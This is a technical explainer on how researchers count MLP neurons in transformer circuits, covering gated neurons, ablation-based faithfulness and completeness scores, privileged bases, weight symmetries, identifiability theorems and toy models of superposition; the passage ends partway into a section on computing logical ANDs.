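# Counting MLP Neurons in Neural Network Mechanisms and the Privileged-Basis Assumption

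## What an MLP neuron is and how neurons in a mechanism are counted

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain, from a neural network's weights and internal values, how the network produces a particular behaviour, such as choosing "have" over "has" after a plural subject. Researchers often measure the size of a mechanism in neurons, for example a few hundred out of several hundred thousand in the whole model. This count is a proxy for the length of the explanation, since someone has to work out what each neuron does. It is informative only if the neuron is a sensible unit.

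MLP neurons belong to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), one of the two main components of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds two vectors to it, one from attention heads, which move information between token positions, and one from an MLP, which processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

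### The layer as a sum over neurons

Let $x$ be the vector that enters an ordinary MLP layer with $n$ hidden units. The layer computes

$$h_i = \sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i\, v_i + c .$$

Here $\sigma$ is a nonlinear activation function, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Neuron $i$ consists of its input weights $w_i$ (with the bias $b_i$), its activation $h_i$, which is a single number, and its output vector $v_i$, which doesn't change after training. The layer's output $y$ is the sum of each neuron's activation times its output vector, plus an output bias $c$, which belongs to no neuron and which many papers leave out. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced a popular way to read the equation, in which $w_i$ is a key that determines which inputs activate the neuron and $v_i$ is the value that the neuron then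 adds to the output.

Newer models mostly use a gated MLP, in which

$$h_i = \mathrm{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the output is again $\sum_i h_i v_i$. Each neuron now has three weight vectors instead of two. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, compensated for the extra matrix by cutting the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048 in his test model. So two models with equal parameter counts can differ a good deal in how many neurons they have, and a raw count does not carry over from one to the other.

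Gating also lets one neuron add $v_i$ in one context and subtract it in another, because, as *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out, its activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. A ReLU neuron can only add a positive multiple of $v_i$ or nothing. Some researchers therefore count a gated neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative. Which unit is called positive is arbitrary, because flipping the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the layer's output unchanged.

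### Activations are not outputs

For example, Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates and 14,336 hidden units in each MLP. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists these figures in its table of architectures, and Meta's own report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), has the same figures for its 8B model. At each token, a layer's MLP activations $h$ are 14,336 numbers and its MLP output $y$ is 4,096 numbers. The whole model has $32 \times 14{,}336 = 458{,}752$ MLP neurons.

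The MLP's neurons are the 14,336 coordinates of $h$, not the 4,096 coordinates of the output $y$. A single neuron usually changes every output coordinate, since its output vector rarely contains exact zeros, and each output coordinate combines contributions from all 14,336 neurons. The activations cannot be recovered from the output alone, because a linear map from 14,336 dimensions to 4,096 sends at least 10,240 dimensions to zero. The activation function acts separately on each coordinate of $h$ but not on those of $y$, so many researchers regard only the axes of $h$ as a privileged basis.

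Papers use the word "neuron" for different units. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any coordinate axis of the model's internal vectors, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it, so its "neuron circuits" consist of coordinates of MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of unit in Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP output coordinates. Two papers can therefore report "neuron" counts for the same behaviour that differ a hundredfold only because they count different units.

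### Features, superposition and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or computes, such as "the subject is plural". Researchers usually assume that it corresponds to a direction in activation space. That direction may lie along the axis of one neuron or combine many neurons.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features, for example to legal citations and also to recipes. A monosemantic neuron responds to one.

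In superposition, a network represents or computes more features than it has neurons or dimensions. The feature directions cannot then all be at right angles, so the features interfere slightly with one another. Researchers disagree about how much this undermines the single neuron as a unit of analysis. Gerstner and Schütze contrast two positions. In their account, Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that features are superposed directions and hence sparse combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took a middle position in 2023, that features are sparse combinations of neurons and some of these combinations contain just one neuron.

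A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Most published circuits use attention heads and whole MLP blocks as units, but a neuron-level circuit treats each MLP neuron as a separate unit.

### Ablation, faithfulness and completeness

To test such a claim, researchers switch off the rest of the network and see whether the behaviour survives. Mean ablation replaces a neuron's activation by its average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

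$$h_i(x) \;\longrightarrow\; \bar h_i = \mathbb{E}_{d \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[h_i(d)] .$$

Under mean ablation, the neuron still adds $\bar h_i v_i$, the same vector for every prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean ablation therefore deletes the information that varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. For example, if every prompt in the dataset stops just before a verb, mean ablation deletes whether the subject is singular or plural but keeps the information that a verb comes next.

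Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for instance as the logit of the right verb form minus the logit of the wrong one, averaged over prompts. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(\emptyset)$ for the model with every candidate unit ablated, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit $C$ ablated, and $m(\overline{C})$ for the model with only the circuit ablated. Marks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues use

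$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\emptyset)}{m(M)-m(\emptyset)} .$$

A perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because it means little of the behaviour remains once the circuit is removed.

In a toy model with four neurons, the logit difference is 1.0 when all four are ablated. Restoring neuron A adds 2.0, B adds 1.6, C adds 0.3 and D adds 0.1, so the full model scores 5.0. The circuit {A, B} scores 4.6, so its faithfulness is $3.6/4.0 = 0.9$. With A and B ablated instead, the model scores 1.4, so the circuit's completeness is $0.4/4.0 = 0.1$.

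In this example the effects add up, so completeness is one minus faithfulness. This relation can fail when neurons duplicate each other. Suppose that A has a twin, and that a later layer uses whichever of the two activations is larger. The circuit that contains only A is perfectly faithful, yet ablating A changes nothing because the later layer uses the twin's activation instead, so completeness is 1, the worst value.

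Both scores are less reliable than their formulas suggest. Faithfulness can exceed 1 or fall below 0, and it becomes unstable when the behaviour hardly depends on the ablated units. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), the empty circuit scored almost as high as the full model on one task variant, so the denominator was close to zero. Resampling the test prompts for that variant could change faithfulness by roughly 122 percentage points, compared with a median of 5.6 across variants.

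### From a behaviour to a number

The usual procedure runs as follows, with the subject–verb agreement experiments of Arora and colleagues as the example.

1. Choose a task and a metric. The prompts are unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and the metric is the difference between the logits of "have" and "has". Each prompt has a counterfactual partner with a singular subject.
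2. Give each neuron an attribution score, an estimate of its effect on the metric. The direct way is to overwrite one activation with its value on the counterfactual prompt and run the model again. With hundreds of thousands of neurons this is slow, so most researchers use a gradient estimate, in the simplest case $(h_i(x') - h_i(x))\,\partial m/\partial h_i$, which yields scores for all neurons from two forward passes and one backward pass.
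3. Rank the neurons by score and keep the top $k$.
4. Mean-ablate the others and compute faithfulness and completeness on prompts that played no part in the scoring (40 held-out pairs per task in this case, after 300 for finding the circuit).
5. Repeat for other values of $k$, and report the smallest one whose faithfulness passes a chosen threshold.

The resulting count is an upper bound, because the top $k$ neurons by individual score may not be the best set of that size, and a smaller set might do as well. For example, if two neurons are duplicates, overwriting either one alone leaves the metric unchanged. Both therefore score zero and rank at the bottom of the list, even though the model needs one of them.

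### Choices that change the count

The count depends first on the threshold. In the four-neuron model, it is 2 at a threshold of 0.8, 3 at 0.95 and 4 at 0.99. Because any single threshold is arbitrary, the benchmark *MIB* (2025) computes faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and reports the area under the curve. It also measures size differently, counting one included coordinate of a component as a fraction of that component's outgoing connections.

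A neuron count also depends on which parts of the model it covers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) kept 200 neurons per layer in the middle and late layers of Llama 3 8B. Their circuit also needs the first MLP, but they kept it as a whole block, so its neurons aren't included in the total. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 on, because the earliest components mostly handle specific tokens and there was no reason to expect them to carry over to new prompts.

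The count also depends on the ablation baseline. Miller and colleagues re-tested a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences like "John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". The original test measured 87 per cent faithfulness. Ablating connections instead of whole attention heads raised the median to well over 100 per cent, and using activations from another prompt instead of means lowered the scores. They also examined a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, where one connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling from another prompt preserves it, so the connection is left out. Their experiments covered heads, MLP blocks and connections, but by the same reasoning a neuron with a large, constant activation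 counts under zero ablation and not under mean ablation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lists three objections to mean ablation: it can push the model into states it never normally enters, its effects on performance are unpredictable, and it removes variation the model may rely on. The paper still uses mean ablation rather than patching in activations from other prompts, because patching made good scores easier to get but produced much less complete circuits.

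The count also depends on the prompts used. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for a single copying task from five models, varying only how common the prompt tokens were. Rare tokens gave systematically larger circuits. Yet the circuits worked on one another's prompts, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99 per cent of their performance, so the extra size did not reflect a different mechanism. The study measured circuit size in connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than in neurons, but neuron counts may be no steadier.

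Finally, counting a neuron separately at each token position can multiply the total. Suppose a mechanism uses the same 50 neurons at four positions in a sentence. Arora and colleagues treat one neuron at two positions as two nodes, so they would count 200. Marks and colleagues do the same when all prompts share a template, but for free-form text they add up a unit's effects over positions and count it once, so they would count 50. Nikankin and colleagues count neurons only at the final position.

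### Overstating, understating and the length of an explanation

Even with all these choices fixed, the count may be a poor measure of how much there is to explain. It is too high when several neurons do one job. For example, suppose a neuron is replaced by two copies with the same input weights and half the output vector each. The layer computes the same function as before, since $h v = h\tfrac{v}{2} + h\tfrac{v}{2}$, but the count goes up by one. A feature spread over 50 neurons inflates the count in the same way, but by more.

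A neuron count understates the mechanism when one neuron has several functions. Nikankin and colleagues sorted arithmetic neurons by the numerical pattern that activates them, such as a result within a certain range, and some neurons fitted more than one type. Such a neuron adds one to the count but takes several lines to explain. Overcounting and undercounting can occur in the same circuit and may partly cancel, so a plausible total is not evidence that individual neurons are the right units.

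Errors in the neuron count matter because the count is a rough measure of an explanation's simplicity. Faithfulness and completeness alone cannot pick out a good explanation, since the entire network scores perfectly on both. Miller and colleagues cite a proposal to add simplicity, meaning a short description, as a third criterion. Identifying one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes only 19 bits. Most of the description goes to stating which inputs excite the neuron and what its output vector does to later layers, and a researcher has to state this for every neuron on the list.

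Arora and colleagues traced a circuit for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the size of that circuit depends on what is counted. Their method returned 257 neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand for their especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. A person can keep six groups in mind, but this account leaves out 234 of the neurons the method returned. Changing an answer by scaling a group is also a weaker test than preserving the behaviour with everything else ablated.

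## Why an activation function singles out the neuron axes

A list of 257 neurons is meaningful only if the coordinate axes of a layer's activation vector differ in some real way from other perpendicular axes in the same space. In a network without activation functions, they would not differ, and a researcher could change the count by rotating the axes.

### A linear layer has no natural axes

Take an ordinary MLP layer and drop the biases and the activation function. Let $W$ be the matrix whose rows are the input weights $w_i$, and $V$ the matrix whose columns are the output vectors $v_i$. The hidden vector is then $h = Wx$ and the output is $y = VWx$. Now rotate the hidden vector with a matrix $R$, and undo the rotation before the output weights:

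$$VWx = (VR^{-1})(RW)\,x .$$

Replacing the weights $W$ and $V$ with $RW$ and $VR^{-1}$ gives the same output for every input but changes the hidden vector from $h$ to $Rh$. This works for any invertible matrix $R$. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a network's input. If a random linear transformation is applied to the embeddings and its inverse to the weights that follow, the model behaves identically, although its coordinates are completely different.

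This makes any count of hidden units arbitrary. Suppose the output depends on two hidden units only through the combination $0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$, so the mechanism has two units. Some rotation turns this combination into the first coordinate of the new hidden vector, and the same mechanism then has one unit.

The residual stream of a transformer has the same freedom, if one ignores the normalisation step that most models apply before each layer. Rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behaviour. This is the usual reason for not treating the coordinates of an MLP output as neurons.

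### Why ReLU breaks the symmetry

With a ReLU between the two matrices, the rotation no longer cancels. Take two hidden units, let $x = (1, -1)$ be the vector that enters the ReLU, and let $R$ be a rotation by 45 degrees:

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt 2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Rotating first gives $Rx = (\sqrt 2, 0)$, or about $(1.41, 0)$. Neither coordinate is negative, so ReLU leaves the vector unchanged. Applying ReLU first gives $(1, 0)$, which the rotation then turns into about $(0.71, 0.71)$. The two results differ in both length and direction.

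Undoing the rotation after the ReLU doesn't recover the unrotated layer's output. Applying $R^{-1}$ to $(\sqrt 2, 0)$ returns the original vector, $(1, -1)$, whereas the unrotated layer would have produced $(1, 0)$. Changing the output weights can't recover it either. The rotation takes $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$ to $(0, \sqrt 2)$ and $(-\sqrt 2, \sqrt 2)$, and ReLU maps both to $(0, \sqrt 2)$, so no later computation on the activations can distinguish them. The unrotated layer leaves both vectors unchanged, so they remain distinct.

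This example also shows why a network might benefit from placing features on the neuron axes. Suppose the two coordinates of $x$ are the strengths of two features, and these strengths are never negative. If each feature has its own neuron, both strengths pass through the ReLU unchanged. But if the features lie at 45 degrees to the axes, the layer gives the same output for one unit of each feature as for two units of the second alone.

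The advantage depends on the inputs, however. If a large positive bias keeps both neurons above zero on every input, ReLU leaves their values unchanged, so the layer is linear on those inputs and its axes are as arbitrary as before. More generally, the argument concerns functions that agree on all possible inputs, which is a stricter condition than agreeing on a particular dataset. In an example from *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), the input data never vary along some direction, so one can change the first layer's weights along that direction without affecting the outputs for those data.

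### What remains free

Two kinds of change survive the ReLU. One can reorder the neurons, provided each keeps its own weights. One can also multiply a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number $\alpha$ and divide its output vector by $\alpha$, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z) = \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \quad \text{for } \alpha > 0 .$$

The output weights can undo a matrix $M$ applied before the ReLU, for every vector $z$, only if $M$ just reorders the coordinates and rescales them by positive factors. $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ changes slope only where some coordinate of $z$ crosses zero. The transformed layer must change slope in the same places to compute the same function, so each row of $M$ can have only one nonzero entry. That entry must be positive, because a negative one would make the neuron's output zero wherever the original output is positive.

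Reordering works for every activation function, but rescaling requires the property in the equation above. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that this property fails for sigmoid and tanh, which are S-shaped functions. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) notes that it also fails for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU common in language models.

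Neither change mixes two neurons, so neither affects how many neurons a mechanism contains. Rescaling can still affect which neurons a researcher selects if they are ranked by raw activation size, because it can move a neuron to the top of the ranking without changing what the network computes. It doesn't affect an attribution score that multiplies an activation by its gradient, because it multiplies the activation by $\alpha$ and divides the gradient by $\alpha$. The effect of an ablation also stays the same.

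### The definition of a privileged basis

The term "privileged basis" comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They call a basis privileged when some aspect of the architecture, such as a sparse activation function like ReLU, encourages features to align with the basis dimensions. They count the tokens, the attention patterns and the MLP activations among the parts of a transformer that have a privileged basis, but not the residual stream, the MLP output, or the keys, queries and values inside attention heads.

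The definition combines a mathematical fact with a prediction about training. The architecture treats the neuron axes differently from rotated ones, as the ReLU example proves. The prediction is that training will therefore tend to put features on those axes. This is plausible because features at an angle can interfere with one another, but it does not follow from the algebra. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wrote in 2022 that a privileged basis doesn't guarantee aligned features and is only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable.

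In 2021, Elhage and colleagues gave three reasons for optimism about interpreting MLP neurons. The activation function encourages features to align with neurons, there are about four times as many neurons as residual-stream dimensions, and information can bypass the MLP. To their disappointment, they still found most neurons hard to interpret. The exceptions were some neurons about five per cent of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

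Axes can also become special for reasons other than the architecture. *Privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that some coordinates of the residual stream stand out in trained models, although the rotation argument implies that none should. It provisionally attributes this to the Adam optimiser, which normalises updates separately for each dimension, and rules out layer normalisation and the finite precision of computer arithmetic as causes. Axes without an activation function are therefore not necessarily arbitrary in a trained model. The mathematics also doesn't imply that a privileged basis makes circuits smaller. Arora and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for why circuits are smaller in MLP activations, which have a privileged basis, than in MLP outputs, which don't.

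### Gated neurons

In a gated MLP, Swish (also called SiLU) acts on only one of a neuron's two readings of the input, the gate reading $g = g_i \cdot x$. The other reading, $u = u_i \cdot x$, is usually called the up reading. The neuron's activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(g)\,u$.

Reordering the neurons still leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as each neuron's gate weights, up weights and output vector move together. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) builds a training method on this symmetry. The method's updates to the gate and up matrices are compatible with arbitrary rotations on the residual-stream side, but only with reorderings on the neuron side.

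Rescaling now applies to the up weights alone. Since the activation is proportional to $u$, one can multiply $u_i$ by any nonzero number $c$ and divide the output vector $v_i$ by $c$. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that any invertible diagonal matrix works, so $c$ may be negative. If the up projection has a bias, it must also be multiplied by $c$, but the gate weights and the layer's output bias don't change.

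The gate weights cannot be rescaled in this way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) explains that Swish lacks the scaling property of ReLU. Doubling a gate reading of 1 raises Swish from 0.73 to 1.76, a factor of 2.4, while doubling a reading of 5 raises it from 4.97 to almost 10, a factor of 2.01. Because the factor varies with the input, no single correction to the output vector can compensate for it. A gated neuron therefore has one free scale, as a ReLU neuron does, but the scale belongs to a different pair of weight vectors.

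### Two input directions in one gated neuron

A ReLU neuron responds most strongly along one direction, $w_i$. A gated neuron has two such directions. When $g$ is large and positive, $\mathrm{Swish}(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to the product

$$gu = \frac{(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2}{4} .$$

The first square depends only on the input's component along $g_i + u_i$, and the second only on its component along $g_i - u_i$. For example, if $g = 4$ and $u = 4$, the squares are 64 and 0, and the product is 16 (the exact activation is 15.7). If $g = 4$ and $u = -4$, the squares are 0 and 64, and the product is $-16$. So a strong input along $g_i + u_i$ makes the neuron add a multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream, and a strong input along $g_i - u_i$ makes it subtract one.

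The product is also large when both readings are strongly negative, but Swish suppresses this case. When $g = u = -4$, the product is again 16, but the activation is only about 0.3. Therefore, only one sign of each of the two directions matters, much as with the direction of a ReLU neuron.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, derive the same two directions from the gradient of the activation. At large positive $g$, this gradient is approximately $u\,g_i + g\,u_i$. If $g$ and $u$ have similar magnitudes, it lies along $u_i + g_i$ when $u$ is positive and along $u_i - g_i$ when $u$ is negative. The average direction at high activations roughly matched this prediction in 300 neurons from three layers of Google's open-weight Gemma 3 4B. Strong activations nearly always had a positive gate, and positive and negative up readings were about equally common.

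They therefore treat each gated neuron as two features, one for each sign of its activation. For Gemma 3 4B, this turns 10,240 neurons per layer into 20,480 sign-split neurons. The total for Llama 3.1 8B would double to 917,504. A circuit's count less than doubles if it uses some neurons with only one sign. If a neuron is strongly positive after plural subjects and strongly negative after singular ones, it seems natural to count it as one neuron with one function. But if its positive side responded to plural subjects and its negative side to cooking terms, counting it once would leave out one of its two functions.

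The two directions are less well defined than the number two. Because $u_i$ has a free scale, one can also write

$$gu = \frac{(g+cu)^2 - (g-cu)^2}{4c}$$

for any positive $c$, which gives the directions $g_i + c\,u_i$ and $g_i - c\,u_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski find the two directions to be nearly perpendicular, and they attribute this to $g_i$ and $u_i$ being nearly perpendicular themselves. But the dot product of $u_i + g_i$ and $u_i - g_i$ is $|u_i|^2 - |g_i|^2$, so the right angle really depends on the two weight vectors having equal lengths. If they are perpendicular and equally long, multiplying $u_i$ by ten shrinks the angle between the directions from 90 degrees to about 11, while the network's behaviour stays the same once $v_i$ is divided by ten. The choice $c = 1$ makes sense where the two readings really do have comparable sizes. Under any choice, though, there is one direction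 for each sign.

### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer, one of the variants in Shazeer's paper on gated layers, drops the activation function but keeps the product, so $h_i = (g_i \cdot x)(u_i \cdot x)$. If activation functions were the only source of a privileged basis in an MLP, this layer should not have one.

The elementwise product in a gated MLP also singles out the neuron axes, even with no activation function on the gate. Suppose there are two hidden units. If the gate and up readings are both $(1, 0)$, the activations are $(1, 0)$, and if both are $(0, 1)$, the activations are $(0, 1)$. Rotating the readings by 45 degrees turns them into $(0.71, 0.71)$ in the first case and $(-0.71, 0.71)$ in the second. The elementwise product is then $(0.5, 0.5)$ in both cases, so no later matrix can recover the difference between them.

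The axes of a bilinear layer are nevertheless easier to disturb. Suppose that two units compute $x_1^2$ and $x_2^2$ and have the same output vector. Since

$$x_1^2 + x_2^2 = \frac{(x_1+x_2)^2}{2} + \frac{(x_1-x_2)^2}{2} ,$$

two units at 45 degrees to the originals do the same job, and nothing in the layer's function favours either pair. The count can change too. One bilinear unit can compute the product $x_1x_2$, and so can two units that each square a single reading, by the identity used above for gated neurons. For any fixed direction in the output, the whole layer reduces to $x^{\top} Q x$ with a symmetric matrix $Q$. The eigenvectors of $Q$ are another natural set of axes, and they need not match any neuron's weights.

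The table lists the changes that preserve a layer's function whatever its weights are. For all except reordering and swapping, the output vectors must change to compensate.

| Hidden unit | Changes that are always free |
|---|---|
| Linear | Any invertible mixing of the units |
| ReLU | Reordering; rescaling by positive numbers |
| GELU | Reordering |
| tanh | Reordering; flipping a unit's sign |
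| Gated with Swish | Reordering; rescaling $u_i$ by any nonzero number |
| Bilinear | Reordering; rescaling $g_i$ or $u_i$ by any nonzero number; swapping $g_i$ and $u_i$ |

### Copies and other redundant neurons

Fixing the axes does not fix the number of neurons. The copying example from the previous section works for every activation function. The two copies can also divide the output vector $v$ unequally, into $\lambda v$ and $(1-\lambda)v$, and one can repeat the split as long as the layer has room. Replacing each neuron in a circuit of 100 with ten copies would produce a circuit of 1,000 neurons with exactly the same faithfulness, even though both networks have a privileged basis.

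In a ReLU network, the copies can also have different input weights. For example, a neuron with input weight 2 and output weight 3 could be replaced by two neurons with input weights 2 and 20 and output weights 1.5 and 0.15. For an input of 1, the original contributes $2 \times 3 = 6$, and the replacements contribute $2 \times 1.5 + 20 \times 0.15 = 6$. Someone looking for duplicates would have to compare the directions of the input weights and ignore their lengths.

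Neurons can be redundant even when no two of them have the same input direction. For example, four ReLU neurons that read $x_1$, $-x_1$, $x_2$ and $-x_2$ can compute the sum $x_1 + x_2$, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z) = z$. Two neurons that read $x_1 + x_2$ and $-x_1 - x_2$ can compute the same sum.

### When a function determines its neurons

Identifiability theorems address the reverse question of how much a network's input-output behaviour reveals about its neurons. The classic result is Sussmann's, from 1992, for networks with one hidden layer of tanh units. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates it for functions of the form

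$$f(x) = d + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i \tanh(b_i x + c_i) .$$

Such a network is reducible if it has any of four defects:

- a unit has output weight $a_i = 0$;
- a unit has input weight $b_i = 0$, so its activation is constant;
- two units have the same input weight and bias;
- two units have exactly opposite input weights and biases.

Sussmann proved that two irreducible networks compute the same function only if reordering units and flipping signs can turn one into the other. An irreducible network with two hidden units therefore has only eight equivalent versions of the same size. He also proved that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller one could compute the same function. In this setting, a function therefore has its own neuron count, the smallest number of units that can compute it.

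Farrugia-Roberts's procedure for finding that number removes units with zero output, absorbs constant units into the output bias $d$, and merges identical or opposite units. For example, it reduces the three units in $2\tanh(x+1) + 3\tanh(x+1) - \tanh(-x-1)$ to one, $6\tanh(x+1)$. Reducible networks are a vanishing minority of all possible weight settings, but Farrugia-Roberts warns that they may still matter in practice, because training doesn't choose weights at random and may favour such simple solutions.

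*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* shows that a deep tanh network's function determines its weights up to the same reorderings and sign flips. The theorem assumes, among other things, that no bias is zero and that no two biases in a layer have the same absolute value.

ReLU networks are harder to handle. In *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered architectures with a single output number and hidden layers that have at least two units and never get wider from one layer to the next. For each one, they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and positive rescaling of the neurons. Their proof uses the places where the function bends. Each first-layer neuron creates a flat fold in the input space where its input crosses zero, and the folds of later neurons bend where they meet earlier ones.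 If the folds cross often enough, one can identify the layer each belongs to and then recover the weights.

The theorem establishes only that at least one such network exists for each architecture. It compares this network only with "general" networks of the same architecture, a class that excludes degenerate cases such as exact copies, so it assumes the number of neurons rather than proving it. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) goes further by giving conditions under which a network's function determines its weights, again up to reordering and rescaling.

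*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) shows that exceptions are more than rare coincidences, because a set of ReLU networks with positive measure has further symmetries, meaning that randomly chosen weights can land in this set. For example, if a second-layer neuron has only negative input weights and a negative bias, it never activates, because its inputs come from ReLUs and cannot be negative. Small changes to its weights then don't change the function the network computes.

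None of these theorems covers a modern language model. An MLP in Llama 3.1 8B has more neurons than inputs, which Phuong and Lampert's condition rules out. The theorems also don't cover its gates or the attention heads and residual stream around it. Even a theorem that did apply would be limited evidence that neurons are good units of explanation. Sussmann's conditions hold for almost every choice of weights, including the random weights a network has before its neurons have learned any features.

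## Theory of how many features a set of neurons can compute

Even when its axes are fixed, a layer doesn't have to use one neuron per feature. Researchers use toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data with known features, to study how far the number of features can differ from the number of neurons. They also prove theorems about how many features a layer of a given width can compute.

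### A toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to compress $n$ features into $m$ hidden units, with $m$ smaller than $n$, and then to reconstruct them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b), \qquad L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2 .$$

Each feature $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The importance $I_i$ sets how much an error in feature $i$ adds to the loss $L$. Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that represents feature $i$.

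In one experiment, the network had 20 features of declining importance and five hidden units. When the features were dense (rarely zero), it represented the five most important ones at right angles to each other and ignored the other 15. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five, at first by placing pairs of features in opposite directions. A version without the output ReLU never represented more than five.

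The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. With $W = (1, -1)$, the hidden value is $h = x_1 - x_2$, and the two outputs are $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0$, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If $x_1 = 0.8$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the outputs are 0.3 and 0, so both are wrong.

Suppose that the features matter equally and each is nonzero with probability $p$. Sharing the unit gives an average total squared error of $p^2/3$, because errors occur only when both features are nonzero. Dedicating the unit to the first feature and always guessing the second one's average gives $p/3 - p^2/4$. At $p = 1$, the error is 0.33 with sharing and 0.08 with a dedicated unit. At $p = 0.05$, it is 0.0008 with sharing and 0.016 with a dedicated unit, about 19 times as large. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement switches abruptly from one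 to the other. The ReLU is essential here. In a similar example, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear readout explains at most half of each feature's variance.

These hidden units have no privileged basis, so Elhage and colleagues also trained a version with a ReLU on the hidden layer. With the ReLU, features lined up with neurons, and as features became sparser, the neurons went from representing one feature each to several. But reconstruction doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and in networks with hidden biases, every neuron stayed above zero, so the ReLU had no effect.

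### Computing absolute values in superposition

For a task that does require the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, with features now ranging from $-1$ to $1$. If features don't share neurons, each absolute value takes two neurons, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution.

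The next experiment used 40 neurons and 100 features, five times as many features as the neurons could handle without sharing. When the features were dense, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were sparse enough, the network used superposition to approximate the absolute values of more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have their own neurons, while other neurons were highly polysemantic. Many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations made them look more specialised than they were.

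Some neurons only corrected other neurons' errors. In one pattern, a neuron reads two features with weights such as 2 and $-\tfrac12$ and writes to their outputs with weights $\tfrac12$ and 2. When the first feature is 1 and the second is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to the first output, but it also adds 4 to the second, which should be zero. Another neuron subtracts enough from the second output to make it negative, and the output ReLU sets it to zero. This second neuron computes no feature that anyone would list, but ablating it would damage the output, so a neuron count includes it.

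### Exact answers need one neuron per AND

Logical ANDs make the limits of sharing easier to state. If each input is 0 or 1, the AND of two inputs, $x_i \wedge x_j$, is 1 only when both are 1. One neuron can compute it exactly, as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i + x_j - 1)$. Four inputs form six pairs, so six neurons can compute all the ANDs.

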